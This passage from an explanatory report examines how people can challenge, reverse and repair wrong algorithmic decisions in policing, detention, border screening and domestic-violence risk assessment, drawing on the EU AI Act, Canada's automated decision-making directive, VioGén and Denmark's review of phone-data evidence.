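The limit exists because answers to queries can reveal private data or the model itself. If a formula adds points for nine yes-or-no inputs and returns exact totals, ten well-chosen queries reveal every weight. This would not matter for a tool like the PSA, whose weights are already public. A vendor with a secret formula could return only the label, which reveals less but hides how close the case was to the threshold.

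The agency should give people the inputs from their own record before they make any queries, so that they can use the queries to test corrections rather than to find out what the record contains.

### Burden of proof, gaming and secrecy

Under Huang and Grote's account, the person has to find the error in their own case, while developers and agencies have to show that the model is reliable in general. Finding that error is a heavy burden for someone in jail who has no copy of the model. It would be fairer for each side to prove what it is best placed to know. The man with the withdrawn warrant would produce the court entry, and the county would rerun his score. If the county had deleted the model, the judge should give the score no weight, so that the county does not benefit from the missing evidence.

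Huang and Grote accept that people who learn how a model works may use that knowledge to manipulate it, and that privileged people are better placed to do so. This is a weak objection to correcting past records, because the man can't go back and make a judge withdraw a warrant, and a court can call the hospital to check a doubtful letter. The objection is stronger for passenger screening, where smugglers could use the queries to avoid alerts.

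A judge or regulator could run the queries privately in such cases. The passenger would submit the corrected booking and learn only whether it would still have caused an alert. Freiesleben and colleagues assume in their framework that both sides want the correct decision. They do not say who should supply the evidence or mediate when the two sides' interests conflict, which may well happen when police are defending an arrest.

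### From loans and exams to detention

Freiesleben and colleagues developed their framework with bank loans and exam cheating in mind, and some of it fits public safety badly. They treat a decision as the result of comparing a probability with a threshold. Huang and Grote also assume full automation, for simplicity. In court, a judge sees the score and then decides. A corrected input may show that the score was wrong, but a reviewer still has to find out whether the judge relied on it.

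An accurate prediction can also lead to an unjustified detention, and none of the three kinds of evidence would show that it was unjustified. A bank that knew an applicant would not repay would refuse the loan, but a court that knew a man would forget his hearing might not have to jail him, because it could send him reminders. According to APPR, reminders can improve court appearance rates by about 30 to 50 percent.

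The framework also holds agencies only to their own standards. A defendant may object that the threshold is too low, or that the arrest data reflect years of heavier policing in his neighborhood. Either objection can be right even if his record is accurate and all ten models agree about him, but he would have to base it on the law governing detention or discrimination.

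## Undoing a decision and its effects

A person who successfully challenges the evidence behind a decision can still get very little back. A judge can quickly cancel a reporting condition, and a clerk can delete a score, but neither can return the weeks someone spent in jail. How much anyone can still undo depends on how fast the decision took effect, how long the harm lasts, whether the decision has spread to other records, and whether anyone finds out that it was wrong.

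### Four decisions compared

| Decision | Time to object before it takes effect | How long the harm lasts | Spread to other records | Who learns of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist entry | Usually none | Until someone deletes every copy | Wide, and often across borders | Perhaps nobody |
| Night in custody | Minutes or hours | Mostly ends on release | Arrest record, photograph | The person, at once |
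| Months of pretrial detention | A day or more, until the hearing | Can cost a job or a home | Can lead to a conviction | The person, who may be unable to prove it |
| Use of force | Seconds | An injury or death can be permanent | Matters least | Usually everyone, too late |

A watchlist entry is easy to delete, but a mistaken one can take years to correct because the person listed may never hear of it. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form wrongly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport two months later, and the government then revoked her visa. She sued, and the agent learned of his mistake only when he testified in her case, more than eight years after he made it. In 2014 a federal judge ordered the government to trace the error through its watchlists and other records and correct it. Although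 a person rather than a model made this mistake, screening software treats a mistaken entry like any other.

Pretrial detention does more damage the longer it goes on, and it creates new records. In a 2018 study of cases from Philadelphia and Miami, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention raised the conviction rate, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Suppose a woman with no record gets a wrong high-risk score, stays in jail, and pleads guilty to a misdemeanor so that she can go home. Under the Public Safety Assessment, that conviction adds a point to each of her three totals the next time police arrest her. The new score would be arithmetically correct, and nobody checking it would see the original mistake.

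The use of force may leave no time for a review. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old's bag of chips as a weapon. By the school's account, security staff looked at the image and canceled the alert, but the principal didn't know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the boy, and the cancellation would not have helped him if one of them had fired.

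A faulty decision can't be undone until someone notices the fault. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns to shut down harmful algorithms, including some in law enforcement. Criticism typically began with the public, affected people or their advocates. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems when the study appeared, some within hours of the discovery. In Arkansas, after an algorithm cut their home care, one person wrote to ask the state to turn it off and return to human assessment. Nobody in the state could explain the cut, yet the algorithm stayed in use for about three years. The sample contains only faults that someone campaigned about, so it can't show how many go unnoticed. Switching off a system also leaves its old decisions in force until someone reviews them.

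### Reversibility in the AI Act

Article 7 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to weigh 11 criteria before adding a new use to Annex III, the list of high-risk systems. One criterion is whether a system's outcomes are "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct them. Outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible, so a wrongful night in a cell does not count, even if the person is released in the morning.

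Another criterion is whether existing law already gives people effective redress. The Act requires the Commission to leave out claims for damages when it assesses this, so a government can't cite victims' ability to sue for money as evidence that a system is low-risk.

The Commission uses these criteria when it extends the list, and they apply to Annex III uses from December 2027. They do not give individuals a right to have a decision reversed. They are still a sensible standard for an agency planning a new system, because an agency that follows them cannot treat an appeal procedure as proof that its mistakes are harmless.

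The European Commission's *Article 14* requires vendors to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing its use disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop the system, where appropriate and proportionate. The Baltimore County security staff had that power over the alert and used it. But the article concerns the output, and withdrawing an alert doesn't by itself stop an officer who has already acted on it. An agency has to arrange separately for a cancellation to reach everyone who received the original alert.

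### Canada's impact levels

Canada ties its safeguards to how long the effects of a decision are likely to last. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels and sets duties for each.

| Level | Typical effects | Explanation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | General explanation of common results, published online | The system may decide alone |
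| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Individual explanation if the decision denies a benefit or service, or involves regulatory action | The system may decide alone |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | As for level II | A human makes the final decision, with set points for intervention along the way |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | As for level II | As for level III, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

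The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government amended the directive on June 24, 2025. The table follows the earlier version, so a reviewer should check the current wording before relying on a particular duty. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the four levels and proposed additions useful to reviewers. Individual explanations would include how officers used the output, departments would record each human override of the system, and ways to challenge a decision would have to be timely, effective and easy to access.

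The directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign off on each case, which is how agencies can avoid many of the European rights.

But a system with irreversible effects does not automatically reach level IV. A department answers a questionnaire, and the level depends on the total score. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the risk questions carry up to 169 points. Questions about impact, which include reversibility and duration, account for at most 52 of them:

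52 / 169 = 31%

Level II runs from 26% to 50%. A system with the worst possible answers on impact would therefore still be at level II, where it may decide alone, unless it also scored about 35 points in other areas, such as its data or algorithm, which would move it to level III. Most systems that harmful would probably score some of those points.

Good safeguards can also lower the level. If a department scores at least 80% of the points for mitigation, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. A system with 90 risk points would drop from 53% to 45%, and so from level III to level II. A human would no longer have to make the final decision, even though the system's effects would be just as hard to reverse. Requiring a human decision whenever a likely effect is irreversible, whatever the total score, would avoid this.

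### VioGén and the decision not to act

In the examples so far, the harm came from something an official did, but in domestic violence cases the worst mistake is often to send a woman home without protection.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers fill in a form, and the system returns a risk level that determines how closely police protect the woman. The current version, VioGén-2, follows an interior ministry protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). VioGén-2 has four risk levels, from low to extreme, and each requires protection measures of a different intensity, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026).

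The best-known figures on its failures predate that protocol. The New York Times reported in 2024 that current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén had assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low risk. Officers could overrule the system, but they accepted its rating about 95% of the time.

One of the women, Lobna Hemid, reported her husband in 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, and he killed her seven weeks later. Police could have corrected the rating with a new assessment during those seven weeks, but a correction after her death could no longer help her.

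A low rating is also hard to challenge in time. Someone in custody has an order to appeal and a clear reason to do so, but a woman with a low rating may have no formal decision to contest. She may not know that the rating is why she has so little protection. A reviewer should therefore treat a low rating as a decision in its own right, with recorded reasons, and find out when police were due to reassess it.

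The new protocol, VioGén-2, has not ended the problem. *Quesada killing puts VioGén 'low risk' rating under scrutiny* (Williamson, 2026) reports the death of a 38-year-old woman in rural Jaén in January 2026. Police detained her former partner, but authorities had not confirmed the case as gender violence when the report appeared. One death can't show whether VioGén-2 is better or worse than its predecessor.

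The death rate for each risk level is hard to calculate. Confirmation of a killing can come months later, according to InSpain.news' *Spain gender violence deaths* (2026). The annual figures on active cases from the Observatorio Estatal de Violencia sobre la Mujer, an official monitoring body, exclude Catalonia and the Basque Country because their regional police do not report every case. The 95% acceptance rate is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many of the accepted ratings were wrong.

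### Why caution has a cost on both sides

The 55 deaths might be a reason for police to treat more women as high-risk. Suppose 10,000 women report violence, and 50 of them will suffer a serious attack unless police protect them. The numbers are invented, but any imperfect tool produces a similar pattern.

| Women rated above low | Of the 50 in danger, rated above low | Of the 50 in danger, rated low | Women rated above low who were not in danger |
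|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 970 |
| 3,000 | 42 | 8 | 2,958 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0 | 9,950 |

In the first row, a woman rated above low is more than 13 times as likely to be in danger as a woman rated low, so the tool is informative. It still misses 20 of the 50 women in danger because so many women are rated low.

Lowering the threshold identifies 12 more women. But if the number of officers stays the same, each protected woman gets a third as much attention, including the 30 the stricter setting had already found, so the agency could end up protecting the women in most danger less well. More men may also face restrictions for attacks they would never have committed.

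Officials see some of these mistakes more easily than others. A killing after a low rating makes the news, but nobody can tell which of the women rated high would have been safe anyway. Similarly, a judge hears about a defendant who commits a crime after pretrial release, but never finds out whether a detained defendant would have come to court. The visible mistakes push both police and judges to restrict people more.

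The right amount of caution depends on the measure. Let p be the probability of an attack, H the harm if police do nothing and the attack happens, and C the harm of taking the measure when it wasn't needed. If the measure would prevent the attack, police should take it when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H)

Suppose someone sets H at 900, a needless month in jail for the man at 100, and a needless daily phone call to the woman at 1. Jail is then justified only if the risk is above 10%, but the phone call is justified above about 0.1%. The weights are moral choices, and people will disagree about them. With any weights, though, police can act on much weaker evidence when a measure is easy to undo, so the phone call and jail should have different cutoffs.

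### Repairing a wrong decision

When a reviewer finds that a decision was wrong, or probably wrong, the repair has five steps. The case of the passenger whom Brussels border officers questioned because of a misleading booking file shows what they involve.

1. **Suspend the effect.** Stop the harm before arguing about the cause. The border police mark the note on her file as disputed, so that the next officer doesn't act on it. Evidence that is only strong enough to start a review can justify this if a suspension is cheap and safe. Someone in jail needs an urgent hearing, because only a judge may be able to order the release.
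2. **Correct the source record.** The Passenger Information Unit restores the original booking date and return leg in the stored file. If it deletes only the alert, the next automatic check may recreate it. The unit keeps a locked copy of the old file for as long as the case lasts, because nobody can replay the decision without it.
3. **Notify every recipient.** The unit tells the border police and anyone else who received the alert, and asks each of them to confirm the correction. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires authorities to tell recipients when they correct or erase data, and the recipients must then do the same.
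4. **Re-examine cases that share the fault.** The unit searches for other passengers whom an airline moved to a new booking. How wide to search depends on the cause. A faulty model version calls for a look at every output from that version, and a careless officer for a look at that officer's cases.
5. **Compensate.** Pay for what nobody can restore, such as a missed connection, lost wages or time in a cell. A written statement that the alert was wrong may also help her at the next border.

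Step 4 should include people who were overlooked partly because of the fault. If the same booking error lowered some scores, the unit may have missed passengers it would otherwise have checked. In a system like VioGén, the people missed would be the urgent cases.

An agency can't reverse decisions or repair their effects if it can't find the cases. In its *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, NSIRA, the body that reviews Canada's national security agencies, found important weaknesses in the records behind passenger targeting and traced them partly to policies and training that were not detailed enough. With records like those, an agency that discovered a discriminatory rule would struggle to list the travelers the rule had affected.

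### Reopening 10,700 cases in Denmark

In 2019, Danish police and prosecutors discovered that software for converting phone companies' raw data into evidence had left out some calls, and that the data sometimes linked phones to the wrong masts. A missing call could wreck a true alibi or hide that a suspect was near the crime. The authorities began reviewing about 10,700 criminal cases going back to 2012, and prosecutors stopped using phone location data for two months.

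By September 2019 Denmark had released 32 people from custody as part of the review, the Guardian reported. These releases were changes to detention, not overturned convictions, and a release during a review doesn't prove innocence. The software was an ordinary conversion program, not a predictive model. The case is still a useful precedent because the authorities first suspended use of the evidence, then dealt with people in custody without waiting for the other cases.

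A far higher share of decisions can change when only the algorithm's output supports them. Outside public safety, Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined about 22,000 fraud findings that its computer system had made without human involvement, and reversed 93% of them. A criminal case would usually have other evidence, so a conviction might stand even if the output was faulty. A reviewer planning a bulk re-examination can start with people still in custody, then take the cases with the least independent evidence.

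### When checks must come first

If an action's effects cannot be reversed, the checks have to come before it, because an appeal can only establish afterwards that the action was wrong. The EU's data protection supervisor likewise calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter checks elsewhere (EDPS, 2026).

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, would go further and keep opaque machine learning models from making any decision that needs an explanation. He argues that this need depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on the kind of system that makes it. The rule is a good one for detention or force, where an explanation would come after the harm. It is less convincing for a face search that only produces a lead, because the officer can explain the arrest by evidence found independently of the match.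 Police would have to find that evidence before the arrest, and they have often failed to do so.

Checking takes time, and in an emergency the delay can itself do irreversible harm. Let p now be the probability that an alert is real, q the share of false alarms that a check would catch, C the harm of acting on a false alarm, and D the extra harm that the delay causes if the threat is real. Checking first is worthwhile when:

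(1 − p) × q × C > p × D

Suppose one gun alert in 100 is real and a quick look at the image catches 90% of the false ones. If C is the harm of a needless armed response and D is the harm of delaying the response to a real gun, the check prevents an average of 0.89C of harm per alert and adds 0.01D. It is therefore worthwhile unless D is more than 89 times C. If half the alerts are real, it is worthwhile only if D is less than 0.9C. The calculation assumes that the check never dismisses a real gun, and any such mistakes would count against it. An agency needs to know what share of its alerts are false before it can justify skipping the check on the grounds that seconds matter.

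According to a recital of the AI Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two-person check on biometric matches should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people may include the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. This keeps the check quick, but an arrest that could wait a day should be based on more than this check.

An agency can often act at once while delaying the steps it can't undo. A school can lock its doors and move students away while someone reviews the image, and police can set off while they wait for the result of that review. A border officer can question a traveler before refusing boarding. If police must detain someone immediately, the detention can expire after a few hours unless an official who has seen the independent evidence renews it. In Baltimore County, security staff had already rejected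 the alert, so sending the cancellation to everyone who had received it would not have caused any delay.
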